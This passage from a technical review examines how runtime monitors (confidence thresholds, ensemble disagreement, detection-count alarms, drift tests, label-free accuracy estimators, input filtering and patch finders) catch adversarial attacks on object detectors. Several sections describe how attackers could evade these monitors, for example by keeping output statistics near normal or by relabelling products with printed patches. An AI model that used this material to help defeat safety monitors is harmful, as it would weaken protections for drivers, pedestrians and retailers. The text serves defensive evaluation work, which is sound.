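Before the attack, the count was 1 at all three thresholds. A monitor that checks for that count would raise an alarm at 0.3 and 0.5 but miss the failure at 0.4.

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar effect with YOLOv8 on a real photograph. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector reported wrong objects as the attack progressed, then nothing at the 90th step. At a threshold of 0.25, it was still making detections, but they had been inaccurate since the 75th step. The attack stops when no detections remain, so it does not need to push scores far below the threshold it runs against. These results come from a single image, and the number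 of steps varies a great deal. On another image, where the box around an orange lay inside the box around a person, the attack needed about 580 steps to remove all detections at 0.50.

Lowering the confidence threshold can bring back an object that an attack has hidden. In an example from *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a detector misses a stop sign with an adversarial patch but finds it at a lower threshold. The lower threshold also lets through a false detection elsewhere in the image.

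Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of the threshold on 331 photographs that each contained one person. They digitally placed an adversarial patch on the person's body, with a separate patch optimised for each model. Three of the detectors find objects from a text description, such as "person":

| Attack success at threshold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
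|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 4.5% | 29.3% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 3.6% | 22.5% | 54.9% | 77.4% |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 16.8% | 18.2% | 23.1% |

Liang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if none of the person boxes the detector reported had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real person. Success therefore includes both an empty output and an output with every box in the wrong place. They included only images on which the detector could still locate the person when a plain grey patch covered the same area as the adversarial pattern, to separate the pattern's effect from that of covering part of the body.

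By this definition, a higher threshold can only remove boxes, so on a fixed set of images attack success cannot fall as the threshold rises, but the size of the increase varies. Grounding DINO Tiny still had a well-placed box on 95.5% of the images at a threshold of 0.1, but on only 18.8% at 0.4. The patch had mostly lowered the scores of good boxes instead of moving or deleting them. Raising the threshold had a weaker effect for the conventional detector YOLO11s, whose patch succeeded on 67.2% of images at 0.1 and 83.8% at 0.7.

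A detector passes the test if one box is on the person, even if it also reports 20 false ones, so the attack's low success rate at a threshold of 0.1 does not mean that the output was good. A system running at a threshold this low might still detect the person but would have to deal with many more false detections.

Liang and colleagues separated missing boxes from misplaced ones only at each model's standard threshold, which was 0.3 for Grounding DINO Tiny. On the 331 photographs, 78% of that detector's failures were missing boxes. On 999 street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, the same patch at the same threshold succeeded about as often (62.1%), but only 14% of the failures were missing boxes. In the rest, the detector put a box on the patch or somewhere else that did not match the person. The type of failure therefore depends on the kind of scene as well as the threshold. A monitor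 that raises an alarm when it receives no person box would have caught most of the failures on the photographs but few of those on the street.

The paper describes the misplaced boxes as confident but does not report their scores, so for the detectors, "confident" may mean only that the boxes passed the threshold. Some newer models return no score. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, writes box coordinates as ordinary text. The patch made it fail on 20.1% of the photographs and 39.7% of the street scenes, and the model never returned an empty answer. An engineer can't set a confidence threshold for such a model, and a monitor that uses confidence scores has no input.

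### Disagreement between several detectors

A system can run several models and measure how much their answers differ, instead of relying on one model's confidence. Wu and colleagues did this with ten versions of a small YOLO detector. For every video frame, a separate network turns random numbers into slight changes to the detector's parameters. The same numbers determine how pixels are shuffled within small blocks of each version's copy of the image. An attacker who knows the whole design still cannot know which ten versions will run on the next frame.

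For each candidate box, the system calculates the variance of the objectness scores across the ten versions. Suppose five versions give a candidate a score of 0.8 and the other five give it 0.1. The average is 0.45 and the variance is 0.12. If all ten versions give another candidate 0.45, the average is the same but the variance is zero. Wu and colleagues found that stop signs hidden by a patch tended to have high variance, like the first candidate, because the patch fooled some versions and not others. Ordinary false detections had lower variance. The system therefore keeps a low-scoring candidate if it is among the ten with the highest variance.

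On COCO images of stop signs, this defence cut the patch's success rate from 72.8% to 19.5%. The patch succeeded if the sign was missing, mislabelled or badly located. On clean images, mAP@50 fell only slightly, from 0.562 to 0.541. The ten versions had to differ substantially for the defence to work. In a test that kept every detection from any version, changing only the parameters left the success rate at 61.3%, and adding the shuffled images brought it down to 19.5%.

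Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. The best attack succeeded 25.7% of the time, and attacks that also tried to defeat the disagreement rule did no better. This is the strongest evidence here that an uncertainty measure can survive an adaptive attack on a detector, although the test covered only one type of patch attack and attackers without access to the random numbers.

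The evidence also applies only to hidden objects. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that fabricate objects, and their rule could make these attacks worse because it treats disagreement as a sign that a real object is present. If a false box appeared in only some of the versions, the system might keep it because they disagreed. A false box with a confidence of 0.5 or more would enter the output regardless of disagreement. To catch wrong boxes like EMS-YOLO's, a monitor would need to treat disagreement as a sign that a box may be wrong, which would also cast doubt on the stop signs that the system had recovered.

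Speed is another limit. On an embedded computer for vehicles, the ten versions together processed 5.4 frames per second, compared with 66.9 for the original detector. The slower rate is about half the minimum that Nguyen and colleagues give for traffic monitoring.

Obadinma and colleagues got a more mixed result with an ensemble of classifiers that averaged the outputs of a ResNet and a vision transformer. They attacked only the transformer. With full access to it, the attack lowered the ensemble's average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637, and they conclude that an ensemble does not fully protect against such attacks. However, the ensemble's ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so accuracy under attack must have been between about 0.59 and 0.69. Confidence had therefore fallen by about as much as accuracy, a drop that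 a confidence monitor could detect. An attack on both models might not have lowered confidence in this way.

### Other measures of uncertainty

Monte Carlo dropout estimates a network's uncertainty by running the same input many times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, and measuring how much the outputs vary. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) tested it on a model that uses lidar to estimate which areas a vehicle can see. When the model had trained only on normal data, its uncertainty rose markedly on scans with false points added. The false points were spread evenly over the area, so the paper tested unfamiliar data rather than an attack designed to keep uncertainty low. The model also labels regions instead of drawing boxes around objects.

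Evidential learning needs only one pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes, from which the system calculates both a probability and an uncertainty:

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)$$

With two classes, evidence of 8 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same probability but an uncertainty of 0.02. A monitor can therefore distinguish a prediction based on little evidence from one based on a lot, even at the same confidence. But the network computes the evidence from the image, so an attacker with full access can try to raise it along with the probability.

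In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) used evidential learning to identify attacked images given to a classifier. Their system reached an AUROC of 0.921 on a mixture of clean images and five types of attack. The system was trained on examples of those attacks, and its evidential stage assessed how much the classifier's predictions changed when the image was flipped, blurred or otherwise altered. The result is therefore weak evidence of how evidential learning would perform alone, in an object detector, or against an unfamiliar attack. They also note that adaptive attacks can keep a classifier's confidence high while making it wrong.

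An out-of-distribution score estimates how unlike the training data an input is. Such scores are meant for cases like an unfamiliar animal on the road. In the preprint of *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), Huseljic and colleagues give detectors the goal of recognising object-like things from outside the training data. Oksuz and colleagues consider the usual tests of out-of-distribution detection improper, so it is hard to tell how close current detectors are to this goal.

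Attacked photographs are difficult for these scores because they still show an ordinary street or room. They may produce unusual internal features in the network, depending on the attack. In Obadinma and colleagues' classifier tests on CIFAR-100, a score based on distance from the training data in feature space had an AUROC of 0.998 for an ordinary black-box attack and 0.781 for one that only raised confidence.

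Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin. Suppose an engineer runs a detector on 99 labelled objects and measures how many pixels each predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box. If the 90th smallest value is 12 pixels, then future boxes enlarged by 12 pixels on every side will contain the true box at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the detector's confidence scores are badly calibrated.

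The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, and attacked images do not. If an attack shifts a box of the right size by 35 pixels, the 12-pixel margin no longer covers the object. If the detector puts a box on empty ground, there is no object to cover, so the margin only makes the false detection larger.

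## Monitoring detection counts and other output statistics

The simplest monitor of a detector's output counts the detections and raises an alarm when the recent average is unusually low. The attack on EMS-YOLO removed 29% of the detections and 92% of the mAP, so it would eventually trigger this alarm, but slowly. An attack that changes only the class labels would never trigger it. Confidence, box size and class frequencies can reveal some of what the count misses, and several methods use such statistics to estimate accuracy without labelled images.

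### How quickly a count alarm reacts

Suppose a detector normally reports 7 detections per frame on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The average over $n$ frames varies less than the count in one frame, and its standard deviation, called the standard error, is $5/\sqrt{n}$ if the frames are independent. An alarm set three standard errors below normal goes off when the recent average falls below

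$$7 - 3\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If an attack removes a share $f$ of the detections, the average falls by $7f$. It reaches the alarm level when

$$n = \left(\frac{3\times 5}{7f}\right)^2$$

YOLOv3-tiny lost 99.6% of its detections, which gives an $n$ of 4.6, so the alarm needs five frames. With four or fewer, the alarm level is below zero, and even an empty output cannot trigger the alarm. EMS-YOLO lost 29% of its detections, so the alarm needs 55 frames. An attack that only changes labels removes no detections, so no number of frames is enough to trigger the alarm.

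Successive video frames show nearly the same scene, and their counts are far from independent. If 90% of each frame's deviation from the average carries over to the next frame, the alarm needs about 19 times as many frames for the same certainty:

| Fall in the average count | Independent frames | Correlated frames | Time at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% (YOLOv3-tiny) | 5 | about 90 | 3 seconds |
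| 89% (EMS-YOLO, 100-step APGD) | 6 | about 110 | 4 seconds |
| 29% (EMS-YOLO, 10-step PGD) | 55 | about 1,040 | 35 seconds |
| 0% (pure mislabelling) | never | never | never |

A carry-over of 90% may be too low for real video, because a queue of cars can stay in view for many seconds. At 99%, the time needed to detect a 29% fall grows to about six minutes.

Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because after 55 independent frames the attacked average has only just reached the alarm level, so the chance of an alarm is about one half. For a 95% chance, the monitor needs about 131 frames, assuming the attack does not change how much the count varies. A stricter limit would detect the attack sooner but raise more false alarms. The limit of three standard errors already produces a false alarm in about one window out of 740, or one every 23 minutes if the monitor checks a new window of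 55 independent frames every 1.8 seconds.

The normal average also changes with the surroundings. A car that turns from a shopping street onto a country road may lose far more than 29% of its detections with no attack at all. An engineer can keep updating the reference average from recent frames, but then a lasting attack gradually shifts the reference too and becomes harder to detect. Short attacks are also hard to detect this way. Jia and colleagues' attack on a tracker needed only two or three frames, which is too few for any of the averages in the table to reveal it.

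A monitor also has no clean copy of the attacked image for comparison. Kang and Baek had both versions, so they could calculate that one image had at least 13 times as many detections after the attack as before. If the clean image had one detection, the attacked one had about 13, which would not be unusual where images average 7 detections with a standard deviation of 5.

### Low counts and ordinary failures

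Kang and Baek write that the field had assumed, but never measured, a link between detection count and accuracy. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) had earlier measured a related link, though only for ordinary failures, in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*. They trained Faster R-CNN to find people and cars in two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD. They labelled a frame as a failure if its own mAP fell below a set level, and tested whether the number of boxes scoring above 0.5 could predict these failures.

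When the detector was tested on the dataset it had trained on, a low detection count was a better warning sign of failure than a high one. The researchers had expected crowded scenes to cause failures, so they treated a high count as the warning sign. This gave an AUROC between 0.110 and 0.368, well below the 0.5 of a random guess. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC between 0.632 and 0.890. One likely reason is that a single missed object lowers mAP much more in a frame with few objects.

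The signal nearly disappeared when training used one dataset and testing used the other, where the reversed AUROC would be only 0.503 to 0.619. A low count is therefore some evidence about accuracy in settings similar to the training data, but much weaker evidence elsewhere, and an attacker can make the count unrelated to accuracy.

### Counts in published documentation

Kang and Baek call count monitoring a standard safeguard but cite no documentation from a deployed system that uses it. It is therefore unclear how many operators rely on such an alarm. Documentation for developers suggests that count-based criteria were in use by 2020, at least for testing before deployment.

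*A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes how IBM Research documents AI models. Its main example is a FactSheet for a detector in IBM's public model catalogue that recognises the 80 object classes of COCO. The FactSheet includes detection stability, which is the share of test images on which the detector produces the same number of detections before and after an ordinary disturbance such as blur, fog or noise.

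A worked example in the FactSheet shows the weakness of detection stability. The detector first reports a person and a teddy bear, and after the disturbance it reports a person and a dog. The score is still 1, the best possible, because the number of detections is two both times.

Two other measures partly compensate for this. Set stability is the number of labels the two outputs share divided by the number of distinct labels across both, which is 1/3 here. Bounding box stability compares the total area inside boxes before and after, and is 0.94 here. But if the detector had swapped the labels of the person and the teddy bear and left the boxes unchanged, all three measures would be 1 even though both labels would be wrong.

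Under the FactSheet's looser criterion for adversarial attacks, an image counts as stable if it has at least as many detections as before. Set stability requires only that every original label is still present somewhere. EMS-YOLO's five background boxes would pass the count criterion, and an attack that added 20 false boxes to the correct ones would pass both. Richards and colleagues state in their example FactSheet that it measures only whether an attack removes output, and they list fake objects and targeted mislabelling as attacks they did not test.

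The attack test was mild. It used a single step of PGD on 100 images, with gradients estimated from the detector's outputs instead of its parameters. The results for ordinary disturbances matter more for a count alarm. Random noise or blur cut the detector's stability to about 50% even at the lowest of five severity levels, so an alarm for any change in the count of a single image would go off constantly in poor weather.

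The template behind the FactSheet has ten questions, on topics such as training data, accuracy and robustness, but none about what to monitor once the model is running. Richards and colleagues give an operations engineer the job of tracking a deployed model's performance metrics, but the accuracy metric listed for this detector is mAP, which requires labelled images.

### Counting candidates before suppression

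The point at which a monitor counts also matters, as Event Burst Trigger shows with its flood of candidates that NMS mostly removes. Baek and colleagues report the number of candidates before NMS, which they confusingly call the detection count:

| Input to SpikeYOLO | Candidates before NMS | mAP@50 | NMS time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | not reported | 0.666 | 0.165 |
| Small patch of extra events | 5,695 | 0.646 | 2.245 |
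| Weaker training on event noise | 5,417 | 0.645 | 1.935 |
| Strongest training on event noise | 10,495 | 0.567 | 6.660 |

In the two middle rows, accuracy fell by about 0.02 while NMS took more than ten times as long. Baek and colleagues give neither a clean candidate count nor a final detection count, so the small loss of mAP and their report that NMS removed most of the false candidates are only indirect evidence that the final output barely changed.

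They recommend that operators monitor the candidate count and the NMS time as well as accuracy. Timing NMS separately helps because most of the total processing time goes to the network itself, so even the strongest attack raised the total only from 42.6 to 49.5 milliseconds. On a small edge computer, the attack raised minimum processor use from 53% to 75%, but the peak was 100% with or without it, so an alarm on peak load would not have detected the change.

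Baek and colleagues also tried STRIP, an existing check for triggers planted in training data. It blends each input with 50 clean ones and measures how high the detector's confidence in a given class stays. That confidence should be unusually steady for triggered inputs, but it was not, and the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.55. At a 5% false-alarm rate, STRIP caught fewer than 10% of the triggered inputs.

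Counting candidates before NMS would not necessarily reveal a silent loss of accuracy, because mislabelling can leave both the number of candidates and the number of final detections unchanged. For EMS-YOLO, Kang and Baek report only the count after NMS, so their results don't show whether the number of candidates changed.

### Confidence, box size and class

An attack that preserves the number of detections may still change other properties of the output. Kang and Baek report that EMS-YOLO's attacked output has lower confidence, smaller boxes and much lower class entropy, all of which a monitor can measure without labels. Their claim that this output is indistinguishable from correct operation therefore holds only for a monitor that just counts detections. They report the sizes of these changes in a supplement and conclude that monitoring for this failure looks feasible, although nobody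 has yet developed a method.

Class entropy measures how evenly the detections are spread over the classes. If a share $p_c$ of the detections has class $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Detections spread evenly over eight classes have an entropy of 3 bits. If 90% of them belong to one class and 10% to another, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Such a collapse would mean that the detector had started to report mostly one or two classes, so the class frequencies would also have shifted. Some researchers instead compute the entropy of the class probabilities for each box, which can fall without any change in the class frequencies. Kang and Baek do not specify in their main text which entropy they used.

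Class frequencies can also change while their entropy stays the same, so a monitor should track the frequencies directly. On a street with many more cars than buses, an attack that swapped the two labels would change the frequencies sharply but leave the entropy unchanged.

Class frequencies are the most promising of these statistics for detecting pure mislabelling, because Chow and colleagues' attack kept the boxes in place and could give the wrong labels high scores. Suppose 30% of a detector's output is normally cars and 2% buses, and an attack relabels half the cars as buses. 100 independent detections would then include about 17 buses instead of the usual 2, an excess of more than ten standard deviations. If the attack relabelled only one car, there would be about three buses, which is within normal variation.

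Average confidence is less dependable, even without an attack. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, low average confidence was a modest warning sign on BDD, with an AUROC of about 0.66. On KITTI, the AUROC was 0.320 with one version of the detector and 0.358 with the other, so failing frames tended to have higher average confidence than good ones. A low-confidence alarm tuned on BDD would have tended to flag the good frames on KITTI instead of the failing ones.

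The choice of attack may also partly explain the drop in EMS-YOLO's confidence, since Kang and Baek's attack minimises the summed confidence. An attacker who knew about the monitor could add terms to the attack's objective that keep scores, box sizes and class frequencies close to normal. Kang and Baek did not try such an attack. It would be harder to compute than the original, but nothing in their results suggests that it would fail.

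They do see a different obstacle, which is that they think QCI varies too widely between images for any fixed threshold to work. But a monitor would set limits on confidence or box size, not on QCI, and we can't infer from the variation in QCI whether those also vary too much between images.

### Drift tests and their false alarms

A drift test, which statisticians call a two-sample test, checks whether recent output still resembles output from a period when the detector was working well. It measures the difference between a recent sample and a reference sample from that period, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

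The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for quantities such as confidence and box size. For every score $s$, it finds the share of detections at or below $s$ in each sample, and takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{ref}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s)\right|$$

With 10,000 reference detections and 400 recent ones, a gap of more than about 0.083 would occur by chance in 1% of tests. If an attack raises the share of scores below 0.4 from 20% to 60%, the gap is at least 0.4, which is significant at the 1% level after about 17 detections, or two to three ordinary frames. A test on scores could then be much faster than the count alarm. However, this speed requires a large shift and independent detections, and boxes in the same frame are not independent because they share the same light and weather.

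False alarms accumulate because the test is repeated. A monitor that runs it every two seconds performs 1,800 tests an hour and, at the 1% level, will raise about 18 false alarms in that time. If it also tests box size, class frequencies and class entropy at the same level, the total is about 72 an hour.

The engineer can remove most chance alarms with a fairly small loss of sensitivity. Setting each of the four tests to a false-alarm rate of about 6 in a million would produce one chance alarm a day across all four. For the confidence test, this raises the required gap from 0.083 to about 0.13, which the attack in the example would still easily exceed.

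Alarms caused by real changes in the scene are harder to prevent. Scores may fall at dusk, and in a car park the boxes get bigger and nearly all of them are cars. A drift test would correctly detect a change in each case, but it cannot determine whether accuracy has fallen. Stricter significance levels help little, because the differences are real and become clearer as the monitor collects more data. Separate reference samples for night, rain and different kinds of road would reduce these alarms, but someone has to collect each sample and confirm that the detector was working at the time.

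Drift tests are also insensitive to failures that affect few detections. One wrong label or score among 400 detections moves the gap by at most 0.0025, even if that detection is of the only pedestrian on the road.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate mAP itself from unlabelled images, which a drift test does not do. They compute a statistic of the detector's output, measure how it relates to mAP on labelled images, and use that relation to estimate mAP on new images.

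Average thresholded confidence is one of the simplest. For a classifier, it estimates accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence is above a threshold $t$, which the engineer learns from labelled data:

$$\text{ATC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{confidence}_i > t]$$

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, adapted it to detectors by using box scores, with a threshold of 0.4 for vehicles. An attacker who pushes the scores of wrong boxes above the threshold directly raises the estimate. The mislabelled boxes in Chow and colleagues' example, with scores of at least 95%, would all have raised it.

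Yang and colleagues' own method looks at where the boxes are. They run the detector once as usual and once with dropout in its internal feature maps. An algorithm pairs the boxes from the two runs, and the box stability score is the average overlap of the pairs:

$$\text{BoS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\text{IoU}\big(b_{ij}, \hat{b}_{ij}\big)$$

$M$ is the number of images, $N_i$ is the number of pairs in image $i$, and $b_{ij}$ and $\hat{b}_{ij}$ are the two boxes in a pair. The pairing uses a variant of IoU that also reflects how far apart two boxes are. Dropout tends to shift a good detector's boxes less than a poor one's.

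To estimate mAP from the score, they fitted a straight line to hundreds of labelled image sets, made by changing the brightness, sharpness, rotation and other properties of existing datasets. They then tested the line on a dataset left out of the fit. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 2.25 percentage points of mAP for vehicles, compared with 4.46 for average thresholded confidence. For pedestrians the advantage was small, at 3.29 points against 3.42 for the best confidence-based method.

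The score works for sets of images, ideally more than 50, but it correlated only weakly with accuracy on single images. Yang and colleagues observed the strong correlation when mAP was above about 15%, and warn that it may not hold at 1% or 2%, where too few boxes remain. EMS-YOLO's mAP under attack was 4.2%, below the range in which they trust the method, although many boxes remained.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, avoid the second run by calculating two scores that compare the final boxes with the candidates that NMS discards. For the consistency score, they draw one large box around all the candidates that overlap a final box, and measure how closely it matches the final box in overlap and centre. The score gives most weight to final boxes with low confidence, because a detector that repeatedly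 proposes boxes in one place with low confidence has often found no real object there. High consistency is therefore a bad sign. The reliability score is a weighted share of the candidates that surround confident final boxes, with more weight for high-scoring candidates, and high values are good.

The estimate combines the two averages, with weights $w$ fitted to labelled data:

$$\widehat{\text{mAP}} = w_0 + w_1\,\bar{S}^{\text{consistency}} + w_2\,\bar{S}^{\text{reliability}}$$

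Yoo and colleagues compared the methods on two kinds of image set, Yang and colleagues' altered images and a harder collection with noise, blur, snow and fog. The errors are averages over four detectors and both kinds of set, in percentage points of mAP:

| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.27 | 6.03 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 9.17 | 6.62 |
| Box stability | 6.94 | 6.22 |
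| Consistency and reliability | 4.61 | 3.57 |

(The text of the paper gives slightly higher errors for the last method, 5.03 and 3.60, but the results for the individual detectors average to the figures shown here.)

The averages hide how much the errors depend on the images. For RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 feature network, the error of the box stability score on vehicles was 3.11 points on the altered images and 13.50 on the noisy and blurred ones. Even an error of 13.50 points would be small enough to reveal a fall from 52.8% to 4.2%, if the fitted relation still held under attack. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yoo and colleagues report testing whether it does; their tests cover changes of dataset, image alterations and ordinary corruption.

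There are two reasons to doubt that it would hold. The box stability score ignores class labels, so mislabelled boxes that stay in place under dropout would look accurate. The reliability score rises when many confident candidates surround a final box, and an attacker could create this pattern by raising scores around a false object. However, EMS-YOLO's wrong boxes had lower confidence than normal, so the method might do better against them.

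### Boxes that are consistently wrong

A third comparison uses altered copies of the same image. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, change properties such as the apparent weather without moving anything in the picture, and check whether the detector's boxes stay in the same places. For each pair of copies, an algorithm matches the boxes one to one and averages their IoU, treating any overlap of 0.5 or less as zero. The final score is the average over all pairs of the $M$ copies:

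$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\gamma_{ij}$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the average overlap between matched boxes in copies $i$ and $j$. In the paper's example with three copies, the first two copies each have two boxes, which match with overlaps of 0.5625 and 0.6, so $\gamma$ is 0.58. The second and third copies share one box with an overlap of 0.59. The first and third have no boxes that overlap enough to match, so their $\gamma$ is 0. The score is (0.58 + 0.59 + 0) / 3, or 0.39. The second copy's other box has no match in the third copy, but this does not lower $\gamma$ for that pair, because the average covers only matched boxes.

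Manoharan and colleagues designed the score to compare two detectors on the same images, and report that it agreed with standard accuracy measures more than 90% of the time. That figure depends on excluding less clear cases. In one comparison on KITTI, the score and the F1-score (a combination of precision and recall) were higher for the same detector on 94.7% of the images where the score gave a result. But it gave a result for only 36% of the images on which the F1-score was clearly higher for one detector. When it gave a result for 67% of them, agreement fell to 75.1%.

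Their mathematical argument for the score also reveals its main weakness under attack. They consider an image with one object and a detector that is right on each copy with probability $p$. Two copies agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Expected agreement increases with $p$, the probability that the detector is right, only when $p$ is above 0.5, as Manoharan and colleagues state in their proof. A detector that is right 90% of the time has an expected agreement of 0.82, and so does one that is right 10% of the time. In their simplified case, a wrong answer is an empty output, and the actual score avoids the problem by giving zero to a pair of empty outputs. However, the score does not use labels, and it does not penalize a false box that appears in the same place on every copy. Five stable boxes on background would score as well as five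 on real objects.

An attack is more likely to produce such stable errors if its perturbation survives the monitor's changes to the image. Filtering the attacked images removed many of EMS-YOLO's remaining detections, so its detections might well differ between copies of those images. An attacker who knew which changes the monitor makes could compute a perturbation that works under all of them.

### Predicting failure frame by frame

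The estimators above need many images or a second detector for comparison, but a vehicle needs a warning within seconds. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict whether the detector's mAP on the current frame is below a critical level. This network takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the detector's last layer of internal features, and outputs the probability of a failure.

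On KITTI, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.902 with the smaller of two detectors and 0.846 with the larger. For the larger detector, the reversed detection count would have done better, with an AUROC of 0.890 on the same frames. The internal features were more useful in unfamiliar surroundings, where their AUROC ranged from 0.587 to 0.856 and that of the count was close to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also report that the predictor caught between 52.4% and 81.8% of the failing frames, depending on the datasets and the detector. These rates are hard to interpret without the corresponding false-alarm rates. In the setting with an AUROC of 0.587, the predictor caught 81.4% of the failures. If both figures describe the same test, it must have raised false alarms on at least 28% of the good frames. All the failures occurred under ordinary conditions such as night, rain and clutter.

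A follow-up approach tries to reduce the false alarms by judging several frames together. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) describes a network that predicts which range the mAP over a sliding window of frames lies in, since mAP changes less abruptly between windows than between frames. This makes the estimate steadier but delays detection, as with the count alarm, because a new failure at first affects only a few frames in the window.

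## Monitoring the input image and the network's internal activity

A monitor can look for signs of an attack instead of signs of error in the output. It can search the image for traces of a perturbation, or test whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity on clean images. Most of these monitors do not depend on detections vanishing, so they could catch an attack that a count monitor misses. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that scores based only on the output can miss confident errors, which these monitors might also catch.

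Such a monitor can raise an alarm for a harmless perturbation, and it may miss an ordinary failure in fog or darkness. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that attackers have defeated many published detectors of adversarial inputs by taking the detector into account. Tests with these adaptive attacks are therefore much better evidence that a monitor works than tests without them.

### Running the detector again on a filtered image

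Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, simplifies an image and compares the model's output before and after. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes the method as storing pixel values less precisely or smoothing neighbouring pixels. Suppose a filter rounds 256 brightness levels to eight, spaced about 36 levels apart. A change of 8 levels, the most that an attack limit of 8/255 allows, pushes a pixel to a different rounded value only about 22% of the time. The filter therefore erases most of the perturbation, although the changes that remain grow to 36 levels. A real car usually still looks like a car in the simplified image, but an error that depends on exact pixel values may disappear.

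JPEG compression discards fine detail with a similar effect. Winter and colleagues say that it can weaken a perturbation but is not a complete defence by itself. Monitoring requires less of the filter than defence does, because the filter only has to change the wrong output, as it did on EMS-YOLO, rather than restore the right one.

With an object detector, the monitor has to match the boxes from the two runs and look for any that have moved, changed class or have no match. If it compared only the number of boxes, it would miss a mislabelling attack even when filtering restored the correct labels.

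False alarms are a serious problem because detections near the confidence threshold can appear and disappear even without an attack, as they did in IBM's tests with mild noise and blur. The monitor therefore has to allow some disagreement, and an attacker can try to stay within that limit.

### Wrong labels in a shopping cart

*X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) measured how well this approach works on attacks that keep the box and change the label. Its monitor protects a shopping cart that recognises products with cameras. A thief could put a printed patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the detector labels it as a carton of milk. The detector still reports one product in roughly the right place, so a monitor that counts detections would not flag the theft.

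One part of X-Detect reruns the cart's detector on blurred, sharpened, noisy, darkened and slightly restyled copies of the scene. The other part cuts the product out of its background, finds distinctive points in the image, and counts how many match each of ten reference pictures per product. It then classifies the product by majority vote among the seven reference pictures with the most matches. X-Detect raises an alarm if its own classification differs from the detector's.

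Hofman and colleagues used 17 patches to record 1,700 videos of attacks, and added an equal number of ordinary videos. In the white-box test, the attacker had full access to the detector. In the other test shown here, the patches came from one model and the cart used a different type of detector:

| Monitor | Attacks caught, white-box | False alarms, white-box | Attacks caught, different detector | False alarms, different detector |
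|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies only | 89% | 7% | 77% | 7% |
| Reference pictures only | 98% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
| Both, combined by vote | 92% | 0% | 85% | 4% |
| SAC | 40% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| Ad-YOLO | 13% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

SAC and Ad-YOLO are older monitors that learn what adversarial patches look like. On a different detector, Ad-YOLO raised an alarm as often for ordinary videos as for attacks. White-box attacks fooled the detector 80% of the time, and attacks on a different type of detector succeeded 28% of the time. The catch rates include only these successful attacks.

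Hofman and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. When they used X-Detect's actual settings in the attack, the search failed to find a patch that fooled both the detector and the monitor. They then relaxed the settings, and the combined monitor caught 92% to 96% of the successful attacks. This is stronger evidence than a test with attackers unaware of the monitor, but a patch that defeats the actual settings may still exist. Part of X-Detect counts matching points, and because a count changes in whole steps, it probably provides little useful gradient for a gradient-based attack.

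The monitor takes about 0.4 seconds and checks only the main object in the scene. That may be enough for a cart that receives one product at a time, but a busy street would require many more checks.

### Finding adversarial patches

According to Winter and colleagues, most methods for recognising attacked images in object detection look for patches. A patch concentrates large changes in a small area, so it can stand out from its surroundings. SAC trains a separate network to mark a patch's pixels, then completes the patch's shape and removes it. Ad-YOLO trains the object detector to recognise patches as an extra class.

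Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, where pixel brightness is spread evenly over many values. It marks these areas and uses another network to complete their outlines. PAD, which needs no training on patches, looks for areas that do not fit the meaning of the scene and differ from their immediate surroundings.

SAC, Jedi and PAD examine the image, so they work the same way whether a patch hides an object or changes its label. But they are poorly suited to the attack on EMS-YOLO, because that perturbation covers the entire image, leaving no distinct area to find. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a monitor without this restriction, which computes 51 features of an image, such as its frequencies, edges and texture, and gives them to a simple classifier. The paper reports high accuracy even on new attacks, with frequency and gradient features contributing most. An attacker who knew the features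 could try to keep them close to normal.

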